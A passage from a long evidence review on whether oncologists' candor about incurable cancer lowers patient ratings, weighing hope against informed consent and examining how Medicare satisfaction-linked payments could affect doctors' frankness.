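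The patients answered a 16-item questionnaire on their therapeutic alliance with the oncologist, meaning their sense of trust, respect and shared purpose. They answered it before the visit, two to seven days after it, and again three months later. The researchers measured how each patient's score changed, so a high score from a patient who already thought highly of the oncologist did not by itself count as evidence in favor of candor.

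More talk about prognosis went with a slightly stronger alliance. Visits that scored two standard deviations higher on prognosis talk, or about 8 points, were followed by alliance scores about 0.8 points higher after a few days, which could be due to chance, and about 1.4 points higher after three months, which probably was not. The alliance scale runs from 16 to 64, so these gains are small. More importantly, the confidence intervals nearly rule out a harmful effect, even in the first week. A second questionnaire, on how confident patients were of getting information and attention from their doctors, showed no real change in either direction.

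However, the oncologists had not talked much about prognosis. The average visit scored only 4.1 out of 45, which corresponds to two or three relevant statements or questions, and the highest score was 19.2. The results are therefore weak evidence about very frank conversations. The score also measures how much people talked about prognosis, and a doctor can say a lot about it without being candid. Nobody assigned the oncologists to say more or less, so they may have raised the subject when they sensed that a patient was ready, in which case their tact would partly explain the results. And 45 patients died before the three-month questionnaire, so the later result leaves out the patients who had the least time left.

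The Toronto study adds a little evidence from the start of the doctor-patient relationship. Bach and colleagues found that patients who said their prognosis had not come up scored their satisfaction 1.58 points lower out of 50, after adjustment, than those who said it had. The difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval 3.38 lower to 0.21 higher), but it doesn't suggest that patients are more satisfied when prognosis isn't discussed. However, the doctors had been selective about which patients they discussed it with. Of the 65 patients with whom they said they had discussed prognosis, 45 had an expected survival of a year or more, so the discussion often meant giving relatively good news.

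Bach and colleagues also found that patients who filled in the questionnaire right after the consultation gave scores nearly 3 points higher than those who took it home. They suspect that patients were more generous while the oncologist was nearby. If so, where a patient fills in the form can affect the score more than whether the doctor has discussed the prognosis.

The 2020 review omits the Houston experiment with 100 patients, perhaps because the experiment's videos dealt with treatment options more than with incurability or survival. Its reassuring conclusion about the relationship therefore doesn't account for the most prominent contrary evidence. That conclusion rests on only four studies, including the two large American ones. The third, an Austrian study of 50 people with lung cancer, found that patients' satisfaction did not depend on whether they had asked for and received figures.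 In the fourth, a Japanese study, professionals rated how well patients, families and staff communicated. None of the four studies assigned patients at random to hear a prognosis.

### Teaching doctors to be candid

Some researchers have randomly assigned doctors to communication training. If the trained doctors told their patients more and their ratings did not fall, that would be strong evidence that doctors can be candid without lowering their ratings.

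Fenton and colleagues took their recordings from a trial of this kind, VOICE (Values and Options in Cancer Care). The researchers randomly assigned the 38 oncologists, along with their patients, to training or to a control group. The trained oncologists watched a video and received feedback from actors playing patients with advanced cancer. Their patients had a coaching session with a list of questions they might want to ask, and then up to three phone calls.

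In VOICE, the training improved the overall quality of communication in the recorded visits and made no difference to patients' alliance scores. The trained group talked more about prognosis, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance (P = .11). Coaches encouraged patients to bring up prognosis only if the patients said it was a priority. VOICE therefore shows that communication training didn't harm the relationship, but it doesn't show that the trained doctors were much franker.

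If a patient's alliance score stays the same when researchers can hear that a doctor communicates better, the scale may not be very sensitive to what happens in a single visit. It might then also fail to detect any harm candor does to the alliance. Most patients with advanced cancer depend heavily on their oncologist to keep them alive, and many would be reluctant to say that they don't trust that doctor.

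Fenton and colleagues describe an earlier trial with a more worrying result. Researchers taught mostly junior doctors how to talk about the end of life. Patients of the trained doctors reported more symptoms of depression, even though they rated the doctors' communication no differently. Those ratings covered all the doctors a patient had recently seen, so a change in one doctor would barely affect them.

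Training also often fails to improve what patients know about their prognosis. Dong, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic understanding interventions in patients with advanced cancer*, reviewed 13 studies of attempts to do this, with 1,780 patients in total. Most of the attempts did not work, and 10 of the 13 studies had a high risk of bias. An intervention that leaves patients no better informed can't show whether informing them would lower their ratings of doctors.

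Booklets and videos alone did little to improve patients' understanding. The more successful attempts generally involved a professional who talked with the patient, often more than once. In a trial with 207 people with colorectal cancer, oncologists learned to use a booklet and recording during the consultation. Patients took these home and returned later to decide about treatment. Their understanding improved, and more so after a week or two. In another trial, with 460 patients, nurses assessed how ready each patient was to hear about the prognosis and then encouraged a conversation with the doctor. For much of the last five months of life, these patients had about twice the odds of understanding that they could not be cured.

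GIST (Giving Information Simply and Transparently), a technique that trains oncologists to use plain words and then check what the patient has understood, made no difference in a pilot study. The study had only 33 patients, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

#### Asking first and giving a range

Several methods of candid communication are meant to make the truth easier to hear without changing it. The simplest is to ask what the patient wants to know. Some patients don't want a forecast, including nearly three in ten of the 590 Americans, and a doctor who gives them one anyway is being tactless rather than candid. If such doctors get low ratings, the fault is that they didn't ask. In the Austrian study, doctors gave figures only to patients who asked for them. Those patients were more distressed after the consultation than patients who had declined the figures, but they were no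 less satisfied with it.

Doctors can also give a range instead of a single figure, describing what happens to the patients who do worst, those in the middle and those who do best. The range is easy to work out from the exponential curve that roughly fitted the Sydney oncologists' patients. If the median survival is 12 months, about one patient in ten will die within two months, half will live for between five months and two years, and one in ten will live for more than three years. This is the same forecast as "about a year", but patients learn more about how uncertain it is, and those who are hopeful have a real possibility to hope for.

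According to the 2020 review by van der Velden and colleagues, Kiely and colleagues showed 505 people both the three scenarios and a median alone. About half were attending cancer clinics, and the rest were women who had had breast cancer. The scenarios seemed helpful to 93%, compared with 69% for the median alone. More people thought the scenarios would convey hope (68% against 44%), and fewer thought they would be upsetting (24% against 36%).

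In the Dutch video experiment, however, adding a best case, or both a best and a worst case, made no significant difference to viewers' satisfaction, trust or emotions. Kiely's participants compared the two formats side by side, while each Dutch viewer saw only one version. Real patients also hear only one version, so they may prefer a range when asked to choose without thinking any better of a doctor who gives one. A range is still worth giving for accuracy, but doctors shouldn't expect it to protect their ratings.

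Reassurance probably raises ratings more. In another experiment in the review, van Vliet and colleagues showed videos of an oncologist to 104 women, about half of whom had or had had breast cancer. The videos differed in whether the oncologist gave survival figures and whether the oncologist promised not to abandon the patient. Figures and reassurance each made viewers more satisfied, and viewers were most satisfied when the oncologist offered both. The figures did not increase viewers' anxiety on average. Women who habitually look for detailed information were less satisfied with the figures than other women were.

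Patients' accounts of what gives them hope support the same conclusion. Hagerty and colleagues, also in the review, asked 126 Australians with metastatic cancer how hopeful they found different behaviors by a doctor. Nine in ten found it hopeful when a doctor offered the most up-to-date treatment, and 87% when a doctor said that pain would be controlled. They split almost evenly on whether statistics on life expectancy were hopeful, not hopeful or neutral. But 82% found euphemisms unhopeful, and 75% said the same of a doctor who avoided talking about the cancer and discussed only treatment. The patients were judging written descriptions, however, and in practice they might be relieved when a doctor moved on to the treatment schedule.

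### Why the results differ

The studies seem to conflict partly because they compare candor with different things. In Houston, the alternative to the frank doctor was one with better news. In the Dutch experiment, it was an oncologist who had the same news but withheld it or said that the future was unpredictable. Nearly everyone would rather hear that more treatment may be possible, and this makes them like the doctor who says it somewhat more. It does not mean they prefer silence or vagueness when the news is bad either way. A doctor with a dying patient can always be vague, but can offer better news only by inventing it or by finding some that is true, such as a reliable way to control pain.

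The two kinds of study also involve different relationships. The Houston patients had four minutes to judge a stranger, mostly by the message. A patient who has seen the same oncologist every three weeks for half a year knows other things about her, such as whether she returns calls, and one bad conversation is a small part of what the patient knows. Consistent with this explanation, the Houston patients who trusted the medical profession more found both doctors more compassionate, whatever the message. But a long relationship can also keep ratings up because patients feel loyal or dependent, even if they have complaints about what they were told.

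The timing of the ratings may also matter. The Houston patients gave theirs within minutes, when any distress was fresh. Fenton and colleagues waited at least two days, and their estimate was more favorable after three months than after the first week. The two estimates overlap too much to prove that patients come to view candor more favorably, and nothing in the recorded consultations suggests that ratings fell at first and then recovered.

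The effect of candor on understanding may fade too. Epstein, Prigerson and colleagues (2016), in *Discussions of Life Expectancy and Changes in Illness Understanding*, interviewed 178 patients with advanced cancer before and after a visit at which they received scan results. Their oncologists expected them to die within six months. Four questions tested whether the patients knew that they were terminally ill, their cancer was incurable, it was at a late stage, and they had months rather than years to live. Only 5% got all four right before the visit.

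Patients who said they had discussed their prognosis only at the latest visit gained an average of 0.62 points out of 4. Those who had discussed it then and earlier gained 0.37. Patients whose only discussions were further in the past gained 0.15, which could be due to chance, and those who had never discussed it gained almost nothing. The first two groups were small (18 and 24 patients), and Epstein and colleagues relied on patients' memories and did not ask how they rated their doctors. But if people need repeated conversations to keep an accurate understanding of their prognosis, then a survey taken months after a single frank talk will include many patients of candid doctors who again believe in a cure.

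Finally, the studies measure different kinds of approval. Compassion scores measure how warm a doctor seems, while alliance scores measure whether patients trust and respect the doctor and feel respected in return. A doctor can seem cold on a bad day without losing any trust. The follow-up experiment in Houston found a similar split. When the outcome was bad, patients' general impression of the doctors worsened, but their view of the doctors' compassion did not.

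By a rough calculation, candor would lower ratings in ordinary patient surveys substantially if the Houston result applied to them, but very little if the result from the recorded consultations did. Suppose a third of patients would give a doctor a perfect score, and that opinions follow a bell curve. If candor lowered every patient's opinion by about half a standard deviation, as the less optimistic message did in Houston, only 17 in 100 would still give a perfect score. That drop would be more than enough to produce the link in the 2012 survey. If candor instead lowered opinions by a fiftieth of a standard deviation, the most harmful effect within the confidence interval from the recorded consultations a few days after the visit, the share would fall by less than one percentage point.

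The second figure is probably more accurate for a patient's own oncologist, because it comes from real relationships and recorded conversations. The first may be a fair guide to a single meeting with an unfamiliar specialist who has nothing more to offer. Neither figure comes from the questions in the 2012 survey. A frank doctor might score better on those questions than on a scale from warm to cold, because one of them is about getting enough information.

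## What mistaken hope costs and what it protects

Even if candor never lowered a doctor's ratings, that would not mean doctors should correct every patient who hopes for a cure. Some argue that a patient who is wrong about her chance of a cure has not really consented to her treatment. Others argue that her hope may be doing her good, and that its being mistaken is not enough reason for a doctor to disturb it. Both sides make claims about what patients would choose and how they would feel if they knew the truth, but the evidence for those claims is weaker than either side tends to admit.

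### The case for correcting the mistake

A patient who agrees to palliative chemotherapy because she thinks it might cure her has not given truly informed consent, since her doctors are not offering a cure. Even if she would have made the same choice knowing this, she was entitled to true information when she made it.

The mistake is more serious if it changes what patients choose. Supporters of correction say that patients would accept toxic treatment for a 1% chance of a cure but not for a sizeable gain in life without one. They cite interview studies by Slevin and colleagues (1990), the source of the 1% figure, and McQuellon and colleagues (1995). It is doubtful, though, that patients would refuse treatment that offered only longer life. McQuellon and colleagues asked 115 women treated for early breast cancer to consider a woman with metastatic disease and 18 months to live. None of the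 gains on offer was a cure, but almost all the women would have accepted treatment for an even chance of five more years. For six more months, between 34% and 82% would have accepted, depending on the treatment.

The claim is better supported for small gains. Silvestri, Pritchard and Welch (1998), in *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, interviewed 81 people who had already had chemotherapy for this disease and described to them a woman with incurable lung cancer. Chemotherapy would extend her survival from about four months to about seven, with a 20% chance of severe side effects. Only 18 of the 81 (22%) would have chosen it in her place. But 55 (68%) would have taken it if it greatly eased their symptoms without prolonging life.

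All 81 patients had actually accepted chemotherapy, and only a quarter remembered a doctor discussing supportive care as an alternative. Silvestri and colleagues suspect that some would have refused had they been fully informed, though they acknowledge that people who have just been through chemotherapy may simply not want it again. For chemotherapy with severe side effects, the median patient wanted at least nine extra months of life, but five patients would have accepted it for a single week. One explained that somebody might discover a cure during that week. Another patient turned down even 24 months because she had lived a full life and wanted nothing to spoil the rest. A doctor therefore can't know what a patient would accept without asking. Because most people would accept treatment for a large gain, mistaken belief in a cure probably distorts fewer decisions when a treatment may add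 years than when it adds weeks.

Optimistic patients seem to choose more aggressive care without living longer as a result. *Relationship between cancer patients' predictions of prognosis and their treatment preferences* (Weeks, Cook and colleagues, 1998) reports on 917 adults in five US teaching hospitals who had advanced lung cancer or colon cancer that had spread to the liver. The patients estimated their chance of living six months and said whether they preferred treatment to extend life or care focused on comfort. Those who expected to live at least six months had 2.6 times the odds of favoring life extension, compared with those who saw at least a 10% chance that they would not (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.7). For example, if half of the less hopeful patients favored life extension, 72% of the more hopeful ones would.

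The odds ratio for preferring life extension was highest, at 8.5, among patients who put their chance of surviving six months above 90% when their doctors put it at 10% or less. Patients who preferred life extension were more likely to get aggressive treatment, but their six-month survival was no better after adjustment for known prognostic factors. In the study of 590 US patients whose cancer had worsened despite chemotherapy, those who expected to live longer were also more inclined towards life-prolonging care.

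This is good evidence that expectations and choices are correlated, but it doesn't show that correcting the expectation would change the choice, because a patient determined to fight may talk herself into optimism. The 1998 study by Weeks and colleagues was also about length of life, so it is only indirect evidence about belief in a cure.

Mistaken hope can also do practical harm. *Compassionate Honesty* (Loprinzi, Schapira and colleagues, 2010), a guide to a series of essays by oncologists, describes a common situation in which doctors send a very ill patient home to get strong enough for more chemotherapy. The patient then comes back to an emergency department with a life-threatening complication that neither patient nor family has planned for. The more optimistic doctor in the Houston videos told his patient something similar, and most viewers preferred him.

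### The case for restraint

Patients have a right to information, but they don't have to use it. Some fear that hearing a detailed prognosis would harm them and ask their doctor not to discuss it. *Controversies in Oncologist-Patient Communication* (2012), an ethics article for cancer doctors, calls this "voluntary diminished autonomy". The patient freely chooses to know less and accepts that she will be less able to decide about treatment. A doctor who insists on telling her everything overrules that choice, which the article considers just as paternalistic as hiding the truth from a patient who wants it.

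Patients have sensible reasons for declining to hear their prognosis. Christianson, Reeves and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 young patients, 40 parents and 20 oncologists in the United States for *Preferences for Communication About Prognosis Among Children With Cancer, Parents, and Oncologists*. Nearly all the patients and parents wanted to know the prognosis. The few who did not said they trusted the doctors' plan, were taking things one day at a time, or could not cope with bad news just then.

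Hope may also help a patient get through the day, and many patients want doctors to protect it. In *Anticancer Treatment Goals and Prognostic Misperceptions among Advanced Cancer Outpatients*, Paiva, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) interviewed 90 people whose incurable cancer had worsened, straight after an appointment at a Brazilian cancer hospital. When asked how an oncologist should explain the prognosis, 37.1% said realistically, 44.9% said realistically while trying to keep up their hope, and 16.9% said the oncologist should care only about keeping up their hope with positive information.

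Paiva and colleagues read the last answer as ranking hope above truth. That goes a little beyond the question, because positive information can be true and nobody asked these patients whether they would accept a lie. The survey also excluded anyone who had made clear they did not want to talk about prognosis, so it probably understates how many would rather avoid the subject. Still, 82% wanted realism, with or without an effort to preserve hope. Fifteen patients wanted only hopeful information, but only 10 said they did not want their prognosis, so at least a few wanted to hear it if it was good.

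A forecast can also be wrong for the individual patient. In his editorial *Truth in the Most Optimistic Way* (2001), the doctor Peter Ubel recalls an oncologist who once gave a patient six months to live. The former patient telephoned every year to shout, "I am still alive, you idiot!" Ubel stopped giving specific figures and now tells patients something like "months, not years", which he finds is enough for them to make decisions. This is a good argument against false precision about survival time, but a weak one against telling patients whether they can be cured.

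Ubel also suggests that unrealistic hope can improve patients' outcomes, and cites a study from the late 1980s in which people with AIDS who refused to believe what was happening lived nine months longer than those who tried to accept it. I would not rely much on this finding, because it comes from one group of patients with a different disease.

Zhong and Lynn, who otherwise favor restraint, also warn doctors to be wary of claims that hope prolongs survival.

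The oncologist and ethicist Helft goes furthest in defending restraint, in an essay on what he calls "necessary collusion". As Loprinzi and colleagues summarize it, Helft starts from a doctor's responsibility to provide hope. He thinks many patients who ask what will happen to them do not really want bad news, and that they often want the doctor to put everything in the best possible light, even if that means withholding or distorting some facts. Kalemkerian, who co-wrote *Compassionate Honesty*, replied that Helft's position would be hard to argue against if maintaining hope were the main goal of cancer care. He thinks the main goal is to look after patients' physical, psychological and practical needs, and that hope is only one part of this.

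Helft's argument depends on doctors being able to tell which questions are sincere. A few of the Brazilian patients seem to fit his description, since they wanted to hear their prognosis but wanted only good news. Most did not, and a doctor who mistakes a sincere question for an insincere one deceives a patient who wanted a true answer.

In their commentary on *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, Zhong and Lynn ask what an accurate understanding of prognosis is supposed to improve. They argue that if doctors are offering dying patients largely worthless treatments, it would be more direct to stop offering them than to expect frightened people to study the statistics and refuse. In the SUPPORT study of seriously ill hospital patients, efforts to inform patients, families and doctors had no effect, and where patients died depended strongly on how many hospital beds were available.

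Zhong and Lynn also doubt that patients need precision. Patients in SUPPORT were much more likely to prefer comfort care once they accepted even a 10% chance of dying within six months. A man whose real chance of dying is 80% could therefore be far too optimistic and still make the choice he would make if he knew the true figure. Weeks, Cook and colleagues used the same data to argue that misunderstanding matters, and Lynn worked on both papers. But a patient who firmly expects a cure may never accept that 10% chance. Zhong and Lynn also excuse imprecision only when nobody has misled the patient. Their argument does not affect the point about consent, because a patient can be entitled to information that would not change what happens to her.

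### Whether knowing makes patients feel worse

Recent studies give doctors some reason to worry about patients' mood. Pérez-Cruz, San Martín and colleagues surveyed 201 people with advanced cancer in palliative care in Chile for *Accurate prognostic awareness is associated with increased emotional distress in Latino patients* (2025). About half (51%) knew that their cancer was not curable. They were more depressed than the others, and each extra point on a 21-point depression scale went with 12% higher odds of knowing. The link with anxiety fell just short of statistical significance. However, 34% of those who knew felt very sick, compared with 18% of the others, and being very sick could make people both better informed and more depressed. Unhappy patients may also look harder for information.

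Ozdemir, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022), in *Prognostic awareness and its association with health outcomes*, asked 176 patients in Singapore twice, in roughly their last year of life, whether their treatment would cure them. Patients who said no both times scored 3.87 points higher on the same depression scale than those who said yes both times, and 2.08 points higher for anxiety. They also scored 4.45 points lower on a 48-point scale of spiritual well-being (meaning, peace and faith). The differences in mood are large enough to matter to patients, but the comparison included only about 47 people who said no both times and 22 who said yes. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and education, but not for how ill or depressed the patients already were.

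Singapore patients who were unsure both times also scored lower on spiritual well-being, by 6.30 points, than those who consistently expected a cure. Ozdemir and colleagues warn against taking their results as support for withholding the truth, and say that patients who know their prognosis need more psychological help.

Findings from other research are mixed. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite four studies in which patients who knew more were less distressed and three in which they were more distressed, and they describe the findings on quality of life as inconsistent too. *Cancer patients’ awareness of extent of disease* found no significant link, after adjustment, between understanding the aim of treatment and having anxiety or depression. Before adjustment, 72% of patients who did not understand the aim had anxiety or depression, compared with 20% of those who did, but only five patients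 understood. The evidence is also limited. *What outcomes do studies use to measure the impact of prognostication*, a systematic review, found 34 studies that measured the effects of giving a prognosis, of which eight measured depression and seven measured anxiety.

Knowing that one is dying may be depressing however one finds out, so these studies provide little evidence about the effect of being told. Holly Prigerson, who worked on the study of patients before and after their scan results, told Physician's Weekly that patients who discuss their prognosis with doctors are no more anxious or depressed than those who don't. *Giving Honest Information to Patients With Advanced Cancer Maintains Hope* reports that patients stayed hopeful after receiving truthful information, but the study included only 27 patients.

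Trials of training for doctors have had conflicting results. *Best Practices and Communication Strategies for Informing Oncology Patients About Treatment Discontinuation* (Piórek, Płużański and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial of a two-day workshop for oncologists, after which their patients had fewer depressive symptoms. In the earlier trial, with mostly junior doctors, patients had more depressive symptoms. Both kinds of training covered much besides disclosure, so neither result isolates the effect of candor.

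Individual patients can react to a prognosis in opposite ways. In interviews for *Outcomes of prognostication in people living with advanced cancer*, one clinician thought that a forecast of ten weeks had worsened a patient's pain, while another described a patient who felt unburdened by the conversation and whose pain improved. In some groups, patients who understand their prognosis accurately probably have somewhat lower mood, but nobody has shown that doctors' candor causes this.

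### Withholding, framing, vagueness and falsehood

People who argue about restraint often have different acts in mind. Suppose a woman is about to start palliative chemotherapy for colon cancer, and her doctor expects her to live about a year. He withholds if he never mentions how long she may live. He frames if he chooses which true facts to stress, such as that the drugs may shrink the tumor and ease her pain. He is vague if he says treatment may give her "some more time". He makes a false statement if he says it may cure her. She could come away expecting a cure in all four cases, but only in the last has he told her that one is possible.

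The arguments for correction and restraint permit different things:

| Argument | Withholding | Framing | Vagueness | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | Perhaps survival time, but not incurability | Yes, if incurability is clear | About time, not cure | No |
| Right not to know | Yes, at the patient's request | Yes | Yes, at the patient's request | No |
| Hope as a way of coping | Yes, if the patient prefers it | Yes | Yes, if the patient prefers it | Only if hope outweighs everything else |
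| Uncertain forecasts | An exact figure | Yes | About time, not cure | No |
| Helft's necessary collusion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some distortion |
| Zhong and Lynn's doubts about benefit | Precise odds | Yes | Yes, if it does not mislead | No |

Framing is the easiest to defend because a doctor can do it after telling the truth. Loprinzi and colleagues describe a patient who heard a realistic account of her cancer and then asked her oncologist to be more optimistic. The oncologist agreed. The patient already knew the facts and had chosen the tone she wanted.

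Loprinzi and colleagues also describe an Italian patient who asked not to hear bad news and wanted to continue chemotherapy. Her doctors and family gave her a vitamin drip at home and told her it was chemotherapy. This spared her the side effects and may have helped her die more peacefully. But asking not to hear bad news is different from asking for a pretend treatment, and Loprinzi and colleagues expect that most oncologists would be uncomfortable with the deception.

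Doctors sometimes claim a "therapeutic privilege" to override a patient's wishes for the patient's own good. *Controversies in Oncologist-Patient Communication* argues that this is justified only if the patient faces serious preventable harm, the override will probably prevent it, and the benefits outweigh the risks. Persuasion must also have failed, and the doctor must choose the option that restricts the patient least, which makes partial truths and generalities better than untruths or outright concealment. The article suggests that doctors override patients more often than these conditions justify.

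### Three patients

Suppose a man asks his oncologist, "Will this cure me, and how long have I got?" and she answers, "Let's see how you respond." She may be uncertain how long he has, but "probably months, not years" would be just as honest and more useful. She does know whether the treatment will cure him, and she has dodged that question. The uncertainty of forecasts doesn't excuse this, because she knows the answer, and neither does the right not to know, because he asked. Only Helft's argument excuses it, by supposing that he doesn't really want to know. She could find out by asking him what he wants to know and why, as Schapira and colleagues recommend in one of the essays that *Compassionate Honesty* describes.

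Doctors seem to be vaguer about survival time than about cure. Audrey, Abel and colleagues (2008), in *What oncologists tell patients about survival benefits of palliative chemotherapy*, recorded consultations with patients who had colorectal, lung or pancreatic cancer. According to the University of Bristol, doctors consistently told patients that a cure was not the aim. Their descriptions of the extra survival ranged from "about four weeks" to "a few months extra" to still vaguer phrases. A patient who would accept severe side effects for nine more months of life, but not for four more weeks, can't use a vague phrase to decide.

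Now suppose the man says he would rather not know and will do whatever the doctor thinks best. His right not to know then conflicts with the need for consent. *Controversies in Oncologist-Patient Communication* concludes that he cannot give informed consent and that an ordinary consent form is inappropriate. Instead, he could sign a form saying that the doctor offered him the information, that he received as much as he wanted, and that he has entrusted the decision to a named person who knows everything. This respects his wish, but that person still has to guess what he would put up with. The doctor can help by asking the man how much sickness he would accept for a few more months of life, without telling him that a few months is what the drugs offer.

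The doctor should also make sure that the patient has really declined to hear the prognosis. One doctor, writing for CancerNetwork, describes a patient whose previous doctors never told him that chemotherapy could not cure him. Their reason was that he hadn't brought it up and "seemed to want a hopeful approach". Silence is poor evidence that a patient doesn't want to know. One parent interviewed by Christianson and colleagues had not known which questions to ask, and most of the parents and oncologists in that study thought that doctors should share a prognosis even if nobody asks for it. Asking first what the patient wants to hear avoids both withholding a prognosis he wants and giving him one he doesn't.

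The family's request is the hardest of the three cases in practice. *Controversies in Oncologist-Patient Communication* describes Mrs. K. M., a 37-year-old ultra-Orthodox Jewish mother of two with metastatic pancreatic cancer. Her family asks the doctor not to tell her how serious her illness is, because in their culture her husband and his rabbi should decide what she learns. But she has repeatedly told a junior doctor that she wants to know what is happening. She also begs the senior doctor for hope and complains that nobody is talking to her.

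The right not to know belongs to her, so her family can't invoke it for her. They may be right that bad news would hurt her, but relatives often misjudge what patients want, and a person's culture doesn't reliably predict it. Zhong and Lynn's doubts don't support the family's case much either, since she has young children to plan for and must decide about a treatment that is unlikely to help her. Her plea for hope is a reason to frame the news gently. The doctor can be honest about the prognosis while promising to control her pain and talking about the time she wants with her children.

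The case is harder if her husband tells her he would feel betrayed if she talked to the doctors, and she then cancels the meeting. She may be freely putting her marriage first, or she may be giving in to a threat, so the doctor should ask her about it in private. The article suggests preventing such conflicts by asking patients before a diagnostic test who should hear the results. They can choose to hear the results alone or with their family, have their family hear first, or let their family decide what they learn. If Mrs. K. M. had chosen the last option, her doctor could have honored her family's request.

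## Satisfaction scores as incentives for doctors

Weeks and colleagues published their survey in October 2012, the same month that Medicare (the US government's health insurance, mainly for people over 65) was due to start linking part of hospitals' pay to a patient survey. Science-Based Medicine's *Keeping the customer satisfied* (2012) had noted this change in advance. So when the researchers warned that honest oncologists might get lower ratings, readers could easily imagine doctors becoming less honest to protect their income.

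Even if patients dislike candor, satisfaction scores can discourage it only if the doctor, or someone she works for, sees them. The scores also have to matter to her, through her pay, her public profile or her pride. And she has to connect a low score with what she said about the prognosis, rather than with a late scan or a rude receptionist.

### Learning from a score

Doctors would find it very hard to tell whether what they said affected their scores. Suppose an oncologist speaks frankly to half her patients and vaguely to the rest, and can look up who gave her a perfect score. If frankness cut perfect scores from 33 to 17 in 100, an effect the size of the Houston one, she would need scores from about 110 patients in each half for a four-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If it cut them by one percentage point, slightly more than the recorded consultations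 suggest, she would need about 35,000 in each half. A doctor who sees only an average for the past few months can't make the comparison. By contrast, when AI systems are trained on people's preferences, each rating is tied to a particular answer.

Scores could also reduce candor even if no doctor became less candid in response. If a clinic dismissed its lowest-rated doctors every year, candid ones might become rarer without anyone knowing why. This would happen only if the clinic had separate ratings for each doctor and candor lowered them enough to put a doctor near the bottom.

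When a patient weeps or gets angry at bad news, the doctor sees it at once and knows the cause. If disapproval makes doctors less candid, it probably does so mainly through these reactions, and changing the payment rules would not stop that.

### How Medicare pays hospitals

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, withholds 2% of participating hospitals' base payments for inpatient stays and redistributes the money according to their scores. A hospital might get back 3%, a net gain of 1%, or only 1%, a net loss of 1% (Quality Reporting Center, *FY 2027 Baseline Measures Report Overview*, 2025). About 3,000 hospitals take part, and typically half gain and half lose.

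The patient survey makes up 25% of the score used to adjust hospitals' payments for patients discharged between October 2026 and September 2027, according to Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program Quick Reference Guide* (2024). The other 75% covers deaths and complications, safety, and spending. Hospitals' current payments depend partly on what patients said about their care in 2025.

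The survey part has six equally weighted components, including communication with doctors. HCAHPS, the hospital survey program, lists three questions for this component: how often doctors treated the patient with courtesy and respect, listened carefully, and explained things understandably. The questions cover all the doctors a patient saw during the stay, and none is about prognosis. Only the most positive answer counts (HCAHPS, 2024), so a change from "always" to "usually" lowers the hospital's score as much as a change from "always" to "never".

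By a rough calculation, candor would cost a hospital very little money. At the median hospital in the baseline year, 77.5% of answers about doctors were the most positive ones. A hospital starts to earn points at that level and earns the full ten at 86.3%, so each extra percentage point is worth about one point. Suppose 4 in 100 of a hospital's respondents had a frank talk about incurable cancer, and each was 17 percentage points less likely to give the top answer as a result, which is about what a Houston-sized effect would mean at the median hospital. The hospital's figure would fall by 0.7 percentage points, and if its base payments were $100 million a year, it would lose about $6,000. The true loss could be a few times larger, because few hospitals get close to full marks and each point therefore earns more than its nominal share of the pool. Even then it would be tiny, and the hospital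 would bear it, not the oncologist.

The survey also leaves out many of the patients most likely to have heard a frank prognosis, since hospitals don't send it to people they discharge to hospice. The rules also exempt eleven specialist cancer hospitals from this payment system, according to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). These hospitals report quality data, but *Hospital Quality Initiative*, an older guidance page from the US health department, describes this reporting as carrying no Medicare penalty or incentive.

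### How Medicare pays cancer doctors

Patients usually discuss palliative chemotherapy in a clinic, where different payment rules apply. Under Medicare's main quality program for doctors, a patient survey is optional for medical groups, according to CMS's *CAHPS for MIPS Survey*. It is required for accountable care organizations, which are networks of doctors and hospitals that share responsibility for patients' costs and care. CMS publishes some of the results on doctors' and groups' profile pages, so a low score can matter even when little money is involved. MDinteractive's *MVP ID*, a vendor's guide to the program's cancer track, lists the survey as one of several quality measures from which a group reports four, so a group worried about its ratings can choose others.

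The Enhancing Oncology Model is more relevant to conversations about prognosis. In this voluntary scheme, which runs until June 2030, cancer practices take responsibility for Medicare's spending on a patient during six-month periods of drug treatment for any of seven cancers, including lung and colorectal. CMS's *EOM Frequently Asked Questions* sets out two levels of risk. At the lower level, a practice can earn up to 4% of a benchmark amount for keeping spending low, or owe up to 2% for overspending. At the higher level, the limits are 12% and 6%. Quality scores adjust what the practice earns or owes. The patient survey provides 12 of the 69 possible quality points, according to CMS's *Enhancing Oncology Model (EOM) Payment Methodology Changes* (2024).

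These survey points go to the practice as a whole. The scored questions draw on a standard survey whose items appear in *CAHPS Cancer Care Survey Measures*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Patients report whether the "cancer care team" explained things clearly, listened, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and whether it talked about pain, energy and emotional problems. No item covers cure or life expectancy, and neither do the optional questions about information from the team in AHRQ's *Supplemental Items for the CAHPS Cancer Care Survey*. One of those optional questions covers whether the team explained the next steps in treatment, and a doctor could do well on it by going straight from the scan to the treatment schedule without discussing prognosis.

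CMS asks some patients about end-of-life care, but its *EOM Quality Measures Guide* (2025) states that their answers don't count towards payment. In an earlier oncology scheme, CMS also calculated a score for shared decision-making but didn't count it towards payment. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the score wasn't reliable enough in testing for that use.

Other parts of the oncology model may encourage candor. Practices can earn 12 points if enough of the patients who die spend at least their last three days in hospice, and another 12 if few receive chemotherapy in their last 14 days, which together is twice what the survey is worth. A practice whose patients expect a cure will probably struggle with both measures, since patients who are more hopeful about survival tend to prefer life-prolonging treatment. Practices must also write each patient a care plan with 13 components from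 the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, including prognosis and treatment goals, though a doctor can fill in the plan without having a proper conversation.

Outside Medicare, health plans and employers can tie an individual doctor's pay to patient ratings on their own terms. An oncologist with such a contract has more income at risk from low ratings than under the Medicare schemes alone.

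### The Cost of Satisfaction

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) provides the best-known evidence that patient satisfaction might be a harmful target. Fenton, who later led the study of recorded cancer consultations, and three colleagues used a national survey that followed 51,946 US adults for two years each. In the first year, people rated how often their doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers sorted them into four groups by satisfaction and compared the groups' care in the second year. They also tracked deaths among 36,428 of the participants for an average of 3.9 years.

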